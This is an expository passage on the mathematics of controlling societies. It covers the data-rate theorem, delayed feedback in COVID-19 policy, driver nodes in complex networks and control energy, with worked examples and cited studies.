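ΔH_open has to be the most that a fixed action can achieve from *any* starting uncertainty. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have any of four faults. One repair affects only faults 1 and 2, fixing both, and another does the same for faults 3 and 4. Trying either repair blindly lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. A mechanic who knows which pair contains the fault can fix the machine every time with that one bit of information, removing all 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the pair leaves one bit of uncertainty, which the right repair removes. An office with a few powerful measures may likewise need to know only which of them applies.

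Control requires low uncertainty, as Touchette and Lloyd point out, but low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a good result, since a room that is reliably at 5 degrees is still too cold. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the bound to more general measures of cost.

If every available action adds uncertainty, the controller needs information just to keep things as they are. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map, a one-line equation that can produce chaotic fluctuations. At one of their settings, uncertainty about the position grows by about half at each step. A controller that measures the position to within a certain width can therefore hold it, at best, within a region 1.5 times as wide. The simulated controller came close to this limit.

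### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers found a similar limit for the linear model. Suppose one quantity grows by a factor a at each step unless the controller acts, so that x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), and the controller knows only that x lies in a range of width L. One step later the range is aL wide. The input can move this range but can't narrow it, because it shifts every possible value by the same amount. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal parts, which leaves a width of aL/2^R. The range shrinks over time only if 2^R is greater than a, or

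R > log₂ a

In the first section's runaway economy, errors grow by a fifth at each step, so control needs at least 0.26 bits per step. One yes-or-no message every three steps is enough, because errors grow by a factor of about 1.7 (1.2³) in that time and each message halves the range of possible errors. One every four steps is too few, because errors then grow by a factor of slightly more than 2 (1.2⁴) between messages.

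With several state variables, the calculation uses the system's *modes*, patterns in which the variables grow or shrink together by a fixed factor. These factors are the eigenvalues λᵢ of A. The *data-rate theorem* states that the controller can stabilise the system only if

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

The sum covers only the unstable modes, those with |λᵢ| above 1, because modes that settle by themselves need no bits. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of the theorem. Nair and Evans treated systems with random disturbances in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005).

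The minimum rate keeps the error bounded, but the bound may be large. If new disturbances widen the range by d at every step, the width settles at d/(1 − a/2^R). When a is 1.2, the width is 2.5d with one bit per step, about 1.4d with two and almost d with ten. More bits can't bring it below d, because the controller can't react to a disturbance before it happens.

The theorem also assumes that the controller knows a. If x is exactly 10 but a could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, the next value could fall anywhere in a range of width 2. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits for systems of this kind.

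### A third of a bit per day

The early phase of an epidemic fits the one-variable model fairly well, because each infected person passes the disease on at a roughly constant rate. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every 3 days on average before governments imposed restrictions. Cases therefore grew by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day, so the data-rate theorem requires only a third of a bit per day. A daily case count between 0 and 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, about fifty times as much.

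But the counts lagged behind infections. Pellis and colleagues found that people took about 5 days after infection to develop symptoms, and that UK patients took about another 5 days to reach hospital, where most testing took place. Cases could grow eightfold in the 9 days or more before a new measure showed any effect. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, put the delay at 9 to 12 days, plus 2 to 4 days for governments to decide. Cases that double every 3 days grow 25-fold in two weeks.

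### Growth rate times delay

To see what this does to feedback, suppose that health officials isolate people in proportion to the number of cases, and that their figures are τ days old:

dx/dt = r x(t) − k x(t−τ)

Here x is the number of cases, r the growth rate and k the gain. If x changes slowly, x(t−τ) is approximately x(t) − τ dx/dt, which turns the equation into

(1 − kτ) dx/dt = (r − k) x

For cases to fall, k must be greater than r, or isolation can't keep up with growth. It must also be less than 1/τ, or the reaction to old figures makes things worse. Both are possible only if

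r τ < 1

An exact calculation gives the same limit on rτ, though it allows a somewhat higher gain when growth is slow. Operators fail the critical task at the same limit. Doubling every 3 days means a growth rate of 0.23 per day, so with a two-week delay rτ is about 3, and no gain works unless the delay is cut to less than 4.3 days. Pates, Ferragut and colleagues similarly concluded in *Respect the Unstable* that contact tracing has to be much faster than the disease's doubling time.

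Restrictions on everybody's contacts work differently, because they lower the growth rate. The logarithm of the case numbers then behaves like the integrator in the crossover model, and feedback can be stable even if rτ is greater than 1. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) analyses a rule that tightens restrictions in proportion to how far the epidemic exceeds a set level. The rule is stable if the delay is shorter than π/2 times the average infectious period, or about 16 days if people are infectious for 10 days on average.

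However, a government with old figures has to react gently. With a two-week delay, its response to each e-fold rise in cases must lower the growth rate by less than 0.11 per day (π/2 divided by 14), or the feedback loop becomes unstable. Cancelling a growth rate of 0.23 per day therefore takes at least an eightfold rise in cases. If the response is half as strong as this limit, to leave a safety margin, it takes a 60-fold rise, which few hospitals have room for.

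### Policies that can still work

Casella distinguished between *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic so that hospitals can cope, and *suppression*, which makes it shrink. For mitigation by feedback he required a safety margin, with the growth rate times the delay (rτ) below 0.156. With a delay of 12 days, cases can then double no faster than about every 53 days. That requires the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to be already below about 1.1. In early 2020 it was between 2 and 3 by most official estimates.

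Suppression can work if governments start early and make it strict enough. A lockdown that brings R well below 1 shrinks the epidemic whatever its exact size, so governments can choose it without up-to-date figures, just as the train driver can choose "stop".

A *trigger rule* switches between the two states. Suppose a government locks down when reported daily infections rise above 1,000 and reopens when they fall below 1,000. Infections double every 3 days while the country is open and halve every 10 days during a lockdown. Ignoring immunity, this leads to a repeating cycle:

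| Delay (days) | Each lockdown (days) | Each open period (days) | Peak daily infections | Average daily infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 39 | 12 | 8,000 | 2,800 |
| 14 | 61 | 18 | 25,400 | 5,900 |

The country spends 77% of the time in lockdown in every row, because that share depends only on how fast infections grow and shrink. The delay and the threshold determine how many people fall ill. A trigger at 100 infections, for example, would mean a tenth as many infections for the same time in lockdown. Delaying a lockdown to protect the economy therefore doesn't reduce the time in lockdown under this rule once the cycle is running.

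*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* reports a similar result for a rule with a proportional and an integral term. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 let the controller use more than twice the gain. In the simulation, this reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

Low case numbers also help contact tracers. Suppose tracers can handle 1,000 cases a day, and that R is 0.9 for traced cases and 1.3 for the rest. At 1,200 cases a day the average R is below 1 and the epidemic shrinks. Above about 1,330 the epidemic grows, and the tracers reach a shrinking share of cases. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020) calls such control "meta-stable", because it lasts only until a large enough outbreak overwhelms the tracers.

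A government can also try to get more recent figures. Müller, Derlet and colleagues (2020), in *Using random testing in a feedback-control loop to manage a safe exit*, proposed testing random samples of the population or analysing sewage every day, which would detect infections before people reached hospital. They calculated that a country could then try reopening with ten times as many infected people as it could by testing only people with symptoms.

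A controller can also calculate the present state from old data and the measures taken since, which engineers call *predictor feedback*. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) uses it to compensate for incubation and testing delays. But the prediction depends on the growth rate. Early studies, mostly from China, put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days. A forecaster who assumed 6 days would expect cases to grow fivefold in two weeks, but if they actually doubled every 3 days, they would grow 25-fold.

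*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time using noisy infection data* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) simulates a controller that repeatedly forecasts the epidemic and chooses between no restrictions, social distancing and full lockdown. The controller receives late and incomplete data and can change its choice only every one or two weeks. It did better than trigger rules and fixed cycles of lockdown and reopening, except when reports were extremely late. Most of the simulations assume that the effectiveness of each measure is known, but no government knew this in March 2020.

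Parag also proposed measuring how controllable an outbreak is by how much its transmission or delay could increase before control fails. The mathematician Alfio Quarteroni told Parlangeli (2024) that a test on a real epidemic would be very welcome.

### What governments did

Pellis and colleagues describe how many European governments tightened their measures step by step while cases kept growing, because the effect of each step took so long to appear. Italy closed its schools on 5 March 2020 and locked down on 9 March, when it had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. India locked down on 24 March with 434 cases and South Africa three days later with 927, both before recording any deaths.

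Pellis and colleagues thought that India and South Africa, by acting early, might have greatly improved their chances of initially containing the disease. Both countries later had large waves, so an early lockdown may only postpone a large wave if infections are still circulating when it ends. New Zealand also locked down early, but continued until it had no known cases in June 2020, and then kept the virus out with strict border quarantine for most of the following year.

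In October 2020 England sorted its regions into three tiers of restrictions, with case rates among the criteria. A second national lockdown followed about three weeks later, and a third in January 2021. The trigger calculation would lead one to expect such waves, but they are not clear evidence for it, because winter, new variants and public fatigue also affected them.

People also changed their behaviour without being ordered to. Casella found that growth slowed before the strict orders in China and France, and after non-binding advice in the UK. The UK government asked people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March and ordered everyone to stay at home on 23 March. Pellis and colleagues found that cases began to fall below the exponential trend around 22 March, too early for the order to have had an effect.

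People who respond to news form a second feedback loop, which can be faster than the official one. In early March 2020, a French family could watch reports from Italian hospitals and stay at home before French figures were alarming. Analysts who credit the whole slowdown to official orders will overestimate what orders can do. People may also relax as the news improves, which would push R back up without any change in the rules.

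### Many things growing at once

By the data-rate theorem, controlling something that doubles every T days takes at least 1/T bits of information per day, and the minimum for a whole system is the sum of the minimums for its unstable modes. A single epidemic that doubles every three days, with a known growth rate and a well-mixed population, therefore needs at least a third of a bit per day. If 300 isolated towns each had their own such outbreak, controlling them all would take at least 100 bits per day.

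Connections between the parts can lower the total information needed for control. Suppose cases in each of two towns grow by a factor of 1.26 a day, and for every 100 cases in a town, 5 move to the other town each day. The two towns' combined cases still grow by a factor of 1.26, but the difference between them grows by a factor of only 1.16, so controlling both towns takes 0.55 bits per day instead of 0.67. If 20 in every 100 moved, the difference would shrink by itself, and a third of a bit per day would be enough for both.

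Connections can also create instability. Suppose two banks' losses would each shrink by a tenth every month if the banks were separate. If each bank also passes on to the other losses equal to 30% of its own, their combined losses grow by a fifth every month, which neither bank could discover from its own books.

Fast-growing modes add the most to the required data rate. Controlling a power-grid fault that doubled every second would take 86,400 bits per day, about as much as controlling 260,000 epidemics that each double every three days. Sahai and Mitter proved, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system over a noisy communication link*, that the channel must also reliably carry a separate stream of messages for each unstable mode. A government therefore can't make up for missing infection figures with excellent inflation figures.

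The formula also applies only to linear systems. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, the sum gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium point, but keeping it within a wider region or bringing it back from any state are fundamentally different problems. People's reactions to policy can also change the modes.

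A real society may therefore need far more than a third of a bit per day, but nobody has measured how much more. Measuring it would require a list of every process that would run out of control without intervention, and how fast each would do so. The data rarely show those speeds, because central banks, health services and grid operators usually intervene long before anyone could measure them.

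## 2011 to 2018: how many points of entry a network needs

A controller also needs places to act on the system. Kalman's test could show whether acting on a few chosen members of a network is enough to steer all of it, but it requires a number for how strongly each member influences each of the others. Nobody has those numbers for a society, and at best someone has a map of who influences whom.

In 1974 the control engineer Ching-Tai Lin showed how to tell from such a map alone whether a system is *structurally controllable*, meaning that it passes Kalman's test for at least one choice of link strengths, with missing links fixed at zero. A system that passes for one choice passes for almost all of them. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as two regions recovering at the same speed, and a slight change in one strength removes it.

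In *Control principles of complex systems* (2016), Liu and Barabási explain the two features of a map that prevent structural controllability. One is an inaccessible node, which no input can reach along the links. The other is a *dilation*, a group of nodes that receive all their links and inputs from a smaller number of sources.

### Counting by matching

Lin's theorem tests a given set of inputs but doesn't find the smallest one. Trying every set is hopeless, since a network of 100 nodes has about 10³⁰ of them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, found a shortcut. Their model is the linear one in continuous time, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, so A now describes how each node affects the *speed* at which the others change. The method has four steps:

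1. Write every node twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver.
2. For every link in the network, draw a line from its sender to its receiver.
3. Choose as many lines as possible so that no sender and no receiver has more than one. This is a *maximum matching*.
4. Give a separate input to every receiver that has no chosen line. These are the *driver nodes*.

If N is the number of nodes and |M*| the number of lines in the maximum matching, the number of driver nodes is

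N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

The 1 covers networks such as a ring, where every receiver has a line but the controller still has to push somewhere. These are the results for two networks of five nodes:

| | Chain (1→2→3→4→5) | Star (1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 1→5) |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum matching | All four links | 1→2 only |
| Receivers without a line | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Driver nodes | max(5 − 4, 1) = 1 | max(5 − 1, 1) = 4 |

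In the star, the centre can't steer its leaves separately. If it influences node 3 twice as strongly as node 2, then node 3 always moves twice as far, and no signal to the centre can change x₃ − 2x₂. The centre and any three leaves can serve as the drivers.

The number of drivers depends on an accurate map of the network. If node 2 also influences 3, 3 influences 4, and 4 influences 5, links a survey might miss, the star contains a chain through all five nodes and needs one driver instead of four. Reversing every arrow doesn't change the number of drivers, but it can change which nodes they are. In the reversed star, they are the four leaves. This matters for data on trust or followers, where it may be unclear who influences whom.

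### Surprising counts

Liu and colleagues expected networks that regulate genes to need few drivers, since their purpose is control, and social networks to need many. They found roughly the opposite:

| Network | Driver nodes, share of all nodes |
|---|---|
| Gene regulation (four networks) | 75–97% |
| Ownership among US companies | 82% |
| Votes on Wikipedia | 67% |
| Trust on the review site Epinions | 55% |
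| Emails | 43% |
| Mobile phone calls | 20% |
| Trust among college students; among prison inmates | 19%; 13% |
| Users of the news site Slashdot | 4.5% |
| Relations inside organisations (four networks) | 1–4% |

The social networks vary too much to support a general claim that societies are easy to control. The very low shares of drivers in organisations come from networks of 34 to 77 people that each have one or two drivers. These networks are also unusually dense, and in one of them 34 people have 830 of the 1,122 possible links. In a large random network, the share of drivers falls quickly as links are added. It is about e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, incoming and outgoing together. That is about 0.7% with 10 links per node and about 0.005% with 20.

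Liu and colleagues also shuffled the links while keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing links. In one yeast network, the share of driver nodes stayed at 96.5% after this shuffle but fell to 8.3% after a completely random rewiring. They concluded that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links each node has. Slashdot is an exception, since the first shuffle raised its share of driver nodes from 4.5% to 27.8%.

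Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links. A node needs no input of its own if one of its incoming links is in the matching, and a node with many incoming links is more likely to have one there. In *Networks dominated by rule of the few*, Slotine told Science News it was "a little scary" that a few people, and not the obvious ones, might control the opinions of large groups.

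But a driver node isn't necessarily influential. In the star, three of the four drivers are leaves that influence nobody. They are drivers because the controller can't steer them through anyone else. Someone who wanted full control of the phone network would have to send separate signals to 20% of its users, or about 7,500 of 36,595.

### The case for a single input

In this model a node changes only when something pushes it, unless the data include a link from the node to itself. A person whose friends all fell silent would keep exactly the same opinion for ever. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, objected that most real systems behave differently. Molecules break down, animals die, and a neuron without input returns to its resting level. They therefore gave each node i its own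 rate of return, pᵢ:

dxᵢ/dt = −pᵢ xᵢ + Σₖ aᵢₖ xₖ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here aᵢₖ is the influence of node k on node i, and bᵢⱼ is the effect of input j on it. The new term adds a link from each node to itself on the map. These self-links form a matching that covers every node, so N − |M*| is zero and the formula gives one driver for any network.

In the star, suppose one leaf loses half of any change in a day and another loses half in a week. A week after a brief push through the centre, the slow leaf still has half the effect and the fast one has less than 1%, so the controller can control them separately by timing its signals.

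A single input may still have to go to many nodes. Cowan and colleagues apply it to the smallest set of nodes from which the links lead to all the others. If a thousand people in a network listen to nobody, all thousand must receive the same signal directly, as they might from a broadcast.

Liu and Barabási accept the mathematics but point out that it treats the rates of return as unrelated numbers. If all the rates are the same, the count goes back to what it was without them. For the five-node star:

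| Rates of return | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The same for all five nodes | 4 |
| Two pairs of leaves, each pair with its own rate | 2 |
| Different for every node | 1 |

People surely differ in how quickly they change their minds, which favours Cowan's version. But small differences help only in theory, because the required inputs become enormous, as they did for the central bank with two regions. Cowan and colleagues call the one-input conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and take it as a reason to distrust structural controllability. They would rather ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that steering it takes excessively large inputs. They also accept that the original model may be reasonable when the controller acts much faster than the nodes return to rest, as with a rumour that spreads in hours among people whose opinions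 fade over years.

*Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* (2025) bases a design method on the objection. The method gives some nodes more complicated internal dynamics and leaves the links between nodes unchanged, but in some networks it does not give the desired control.

In a 2011 blog post, *Is Control controlled by its need to control?*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi called the original result "irrelevant to any real-world network". He was disappointed, because learning so much from the number of links alone would have been very convenient. He wrote that ignoring the network leads to errors, but knowing only the network doesn't tell us enough.

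### The dispute over nonlinear networks

Later in 2011 Wen-Xu Wang and colleagues claimed that a single driver node could control any network of simple nonlinear nodes whose links all run both ways. Their method approximated the true equations with linear ones around a nearby state, steered the system to that state, and repeated this until the system reached the target.

Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, showed that the claim fails even for some networks of two nodes. For example, suppose that the controller sets x₁ and that x₂ grows at a rate of x₁². Near any state where x₁ isn't zero, the linear approximation passes Kalman's test. But x₂ can never fall, whatever the controller does, because a square is never negative.

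The method also fails because reaching a nearby state can require a long detour. Suppose that in the two-variable economy the output gap is 1, inflation is 2, and the government wants inflation of 1.99 with the same gap. Inflation falls only when the gap is negative, so the economy must go through a slump first. That detour may take it far outside the region where the approximation holds. Sun and colleagues add that holding a network in a state where it wouldn't stay by itself generally requires direct control of every node.

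### What a driver node would be in a society

When researchers apply these models to people, x is usually an opinion, written as a number. A driver node in the strict sense would be a person whose opinion an outsider could push in either direction, as hard as necessary and at any time. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) describes setting up a fake profile and taking over a real one as two ways to gain a driver node on social media, but neither quite fits this definition. Whoever takes over a profile controls what it posts, but not what its owner believes. A fake profile is a new source of input, and it has an effect only if people listen to it.

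Full control is also far more than anyone is likely to want, because it means being able to give each member of the network any opinion, independently of the others. A campaign that only needs to shift the average opinion of the four leaves in the star can do so with one input to the centre. In *Target control of complex networks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) call control of an entire large network "neither feasible nor necessary" in most cases, and look for the drivers needed to control a chosen subset. They prove that in a network that branches like a tree, one node can control a set of targets if each is a different number of steps from it.

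Even the finding about hubs depends on what counts as the state. A person can tell different friends different things, so Tamás Nepusz and Tamás Vicsek assigned the state variables to the links instead of the nodes. According to Liu and Barabási, the drivers in that model tend to be hubs with many outgoing links. The centre of the star could then control all of it alone, because it could send each leaf a different message.

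### People who judge and resist

In *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information*, Cremonini and Casamassima (2018) argue that showing a social network to be controllable is not always necessary for steering it, and is not sufficient either. It is often unnecessary because the aim is usually to steer people away from a bad outcome, towards a better one that nobody can specify in advance. It is insufficient because a controller can rarely reach the right people or choose the right inputs and, most importantly, because people notice and judge attempts to control them and may react against those attempts. They mention advertising campaigns that backfired and the criticism of Facebook for experimenting on its users.

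The drivers that the theory recommends can also be too expensive. A celebrity may charge so much to pass on a message that it is cheaper to reach thousands of ordinary users directly. Cremonini and Casamassima simulated both strategies in an artificial network whose members learn by asking each other questions. They intervened only by introducing some members to random new topics, which they considered mild enough to do openly. Both strategies strongly affected who talked to whom and how knowledge spread. But the simulated people could not object, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty that Cremonini and Casamassima consider most important.

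### Steering by adding and cutting links

A controller could also change who hears whom instead of influencing opinions directly, as a company does when it decides whose posts appear in a feed. *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram, 2024) studies this in a model where opinions range from −1 to 1. People move towards the opinions of those they listen to, but may ignore views too far from their own. The controller can strengthen or weaken every link, though only at a limited speed, and aims to get everyone to agree on a target opinion.

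Averaging never takes anyone outside the current range of opinions, so the target must lie within that range and stay there. If the gap between two neighbouring opinions is too wide, the people on either side never listen to each other and the population can't reach a consensus.

Nugent and colleagues prove that even without such a gap, no strategy works from every starting point. Suppose the target is 0, one person is at −0.01, and everyone else is above 0.3. If that person already listens to the others, their opinion may rise past 0 before the controller can weaken the links. Everybody is then above the target, and no change to the links can bring them back.

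If nobody listens to anybody at the start, the controller can reach any target within the range, provided there are no wide gaps. For example, if two people start at −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller sets the links so that the first moves three times as fast as the second, they meet at 0.25. In the proof for larger groups, the controller first gathers everyone else around the two people closest to the target, one on each side, and then lets the two groups meet at the target.

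Nugent and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is unrealistic because the controller knows every opinion and can alter every link. A real platform has far less information and starts with a network full of links, so the impossibility result is probably the more relevant of the two.

### Uses on real networks since 2020

Researchers have continued to look for driver nodes in data about firms and people. *Intervention scenarios to enhance knowledge transfer in a network of firm* (2020) uses them to choose which companies to support so that others don't leave the network. Two ways of ranking the drivers selected largely different firms, so a ministry using this method would first have to choose between them. *Quantifying the importance of firms by means of reputation and network control* (2021) measures a firm's importance by its ability to control others and compares this with its revenue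 and reputation.

*Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdos-Renyi Graphs using Sparse Control Inputs* (2020) considers a manipulator in a random network where people repeatedly average their neighbours' views. When inputs are limited, the probability that the manipulator can steer the network depends on the network's size, how well connected it is and how strict the limit is.

*Minimize Control Inputs for Strong Structural Controllability Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a Twitter network of 180 people discussing feminism and requires controllability for *every* set of nonzero link strengths, instead of almost every set. The people who needed inputs were mostly those whom few others influenced, and again not the hubs. The star example would lead us to expect roughly this, since a controller has to reach people directly if nobody else can.

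*Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) presents a method for choosing a group of committed people who, together with a broadcast message, could bring a population to a desired state. This is a more modest goal than full control. In simulations on artificial and real networks, the method compared well with picking the most central people.

These studies calculate or simulate what would happen on a map of a network. To test whether driver nodes help in practice, researchers would have to act on the firms or people identified as driver nodes and compare the results with those for a set picked more simply, such as by revenue or number of followers.

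## From 2012: control energy, or what steering costs

A system can pass Kalman's test whether steering it takes small inputs or impossibly large ones. Both versions of the two-region economy passed, although the central bank needed inputs of 5 and −3 in one and 100 and −79 in the other. *Control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs, is 34 in the first version and 16,241 in the second. Control engineers had measures of this kind by the early 1970s, and from about 2012 researchers used them to check whether a few driver nodes could steer a large network in practice.

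### The Gramian

Suppose a linear system starts at zero and the controller has T periods. The state it reaches is x = Qu, where u lists the inputs, latest first, and Q has the columns B, AB and so on up to A^(T−1)B. The *controllability Gramian* is

W = QQ′ = BB′ + (AB)(AB)′ + … + (A^(T−1)B)(A^(T−1)B)′

The prime turns columns into rows. With at least as many periods as state variables, W has an inverse exactly when the system passes Kalman's test. The input

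u* = Q′W⁻¹x

then reaches the target, because Qu* = QQ′W⁻¹x = x. Any other input that reaches x equals u* + v, where v has no effect on the final state, so Qv = 0. It follows that v′u* = (Qv)′W⁻¹x = 0, and the energy of u* + v is the energy of u* plus the energy of v. No input can therefore do better than u*, and the least energy is

u*′u* = x′W⁻¹x

If the system doesn't start at zero, x stands for the difference between the target and the state the system would reach by itself.

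In the two-variable economy of output gap and inflation, B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.8, 0.3). Over two periods this gives

W = [[1.64, 0.24], [0.24, 0.09]], W⁻¹ = [[1, −2.67], [−2.67, 18.22]]

Reaching a gap of 1 and inflation of 2 takes a control energy of 1 − 10.67 + 72.89, or about 63. The squares of the inputs, 6.67 and −4.33, add up to the same number.

The energy needed also depends on the direction. Among all targets at a distance of 1 from the starting point, the one that needs the least energy, about 0.6, is almost entirely gap (0.99, with inflation of 0.15). The one that needs the most, about 18.6, is almost entirely inflation (0.99, with a gap of −0.15), because policy affects inflation only through the gap. These two directions are the eigenvectors of W, and the energy for each is 1 divided by its eigenvalue (1.68 and 0.054, respectively).

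Engineers use W more to measure control energy than to plan inputs. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that they seldom apply the least-energy input, because it is a fixed plan without feedback and is very sensitive to noise.

### Haste is expensive

Over two periods only one pair of inputs reaches the target. With three there are many, and the formula picks 3.17, 0.96 and −1.80. More time makes the same journey much cheaper:

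| Periods allowed | Energy to reach a gap of 1 and inflation of 2 | Energy in the dearest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.2 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, worked out how the energy needed to return a network to rest by acting on a single node depends on the time allowed. When time is short, the energy needed from the easiest starting direction is inversely proportional to the time. From the hardest direction, the energy falls far more steeply as the time increases. In a network of 20 nodes it was roughly inversely proportional to the 36th power of the time, so halving a short deadline would multiply the energy needed by about 70 billion.

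With plenty of time, the energy needed depends on how the network behaves on its own. If every disturbance dies away, the energy falls towards zero, because the controller can mostly just wait. If even one pattern of disturbance grows, the energy needed to steer in the hardest direction levels off, and allowing more time doesn't reduce it further.

### Three measures of steering capacity

W determines the energy needed to move the state in each direction, and researchers usually summarize W with a single number. The *smallest eigenvalue* gives the worst case, because 1 divided by it is the energy for the direction that needs the most. The *trace of the inverse* (the sum of the diagonal of W⁻¹), divided by the number of state variables, is the average energy over all directions. The *trace* of W itself is the sum of the squares of every effect that one unit of input has on the state.

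A change in the economy can improve one measure and worsen the others. Suppose the government's instrument becomes twice as powerful, while the effect of the gap on inflation falls from 0.3 to 0.1:

| Over two periods | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of W | 1.73 | 6.60 |
| Average energy | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Energy in the dearest direction | 18.6 | 41.1 |

Measured by the trace, steering capacity has nearly quadrupled, but the control energy required has more than doubled. Lindmark and Altafini (2018) point out in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems* that the trace can be high even when the network isn't controllable. Removing the link to inflation from the original economy lowers its trace only from 1.73 to 1.64, even though no amount of control energy can then steer inflation.

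The trace remains popular because it is easy to use. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, showed that each driver node contributes to it separately, so one can score the nodes individually and choose the best. But Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, found that nodes chosen this way often perform badly in the worst case.

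The worst case and the average can also rank governments differently. If one government needs 10, 1, 1 and 1 units of energy to steer in four directions and another needs 8 in each, the second has the better worst case but the first has a much lower average. Which measure to use depends on whether anybody needs to steer in the direction that takes the most energy. Sato (2026), in *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, therefore weights the average by the changes that matter for the task.

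Often only one variable matters. Lindmark and Altafini prove that moving variable i by one unit, with the others free to end up anywhere, requires control energy of 1/Wᵢᵢ. In the original economy, moving inflation by one point requires 11.1 if the gap can end up anywhere and 18.2 if it must end at zero.

### Large networks, few drivers

Pasqualetti and colleagues give a simple example of a network that one driver node controls in theory. In a chain of n nodes, each node passes half its value to the next, and the controller acts only on the first. The input is halved n − 1 times before it reaches the last node, so it must be 2^(n−1) times as large as the change it is meant to produce there. The energy needed for a change of one unit is therefore 4^(n−1), which is 256 for five nodes, about 260,000 for ten and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for a hundred. If the controller also acts on every fifth node after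 the first, a change of one unit never takes more than 256, however long the chain is.

The general result concerns the network's modes, the patterns that grow or shrink by a fixed factor. With m driver nodes, each period's inputs can push the network in at most m new directions, so inputs need about n/m periods to cover n modes, and by then the oldest have largely faded. If n modes shrink to a fraction μ or less of their size in each period, and the links are symmetric (as strong in one direction as in the other), the energy in the dearest direction is at least

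(1 − μ²) · μ^(−2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1))

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 100 modes and μ = 0.8, this lower bound on the energy is about 6 × 10¹⁸ for one driver, 20 for ten drivers and 2 for twenty. The energy therefore grows exponentially with network size if the number of drivers stays fixed, but it need not grow if the drivers are a fixed share of the nodes.

Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, found the same pattern in real networks, including an Israeli social network and the users of an online forum. With one driver node, the energy needed to steer a network in different directions varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. The highest energy grew exponentially with the number of nodes per driver. The same mathematics applies to observation, so some directions are almost invisible when a large network is watched through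 a few nodes.

Networks that take this much energy to steer can also be impossible to steer in a computer simulation. In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) simulated random networks that all pass Kalman's test with a single driver node. They calculated the least-energy inputs and checked whether these brought the network to within a millionth of its target. The inputs always failed when there were few drivers, and went from almost never working to almost always working when around 20% of the nodes were drivers. The program's 16 or so digits were not enough to invert W when its eigenvalues differed too widely. More digits help little, because the precision needed grows exponentially as the number of drivers falls.

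This also makes the dispute over how many driver nodes a network needs somewhat less important. The theoretical count can drop from most of the nodes to one when each node has its own rate of return, but Sun and Motter found that the number needed in practice depends much less on such details of the model.

In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) simulated networks of 100 nodes and found that those needing the fewest drivers, which look easiest to control, were often practically impossible to steer. With fewer drivers, each must act through a longer chain, and chains of more than seven nodes exceeded the limit of their calculations. A few extra inputs at well-chosen points shorten the chains and sharply reduce the energy needed.

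Nobody knows the strength of social influence to even two digits. The ratio of W's largest eigenvalue to its smallest shows roughly how much errors can grow in the calculation. Even for the two-variable economy over two periods, the ratio is 31, so a 1% error in W could become an error of about 30% in the solution.

### One-way influence

The energy need not grow exponentially. In a long chain of equal two-way links, each link must pass on no more than about half of what it receives, or feedback between neighbours builds up and the system becomes unstable. Signals therefore fade along the chain. A one-way chain has no such feedback, so its links can have any strength. If each node passes on double its value, the most energy needed in any direction is 1, however long the chain is.

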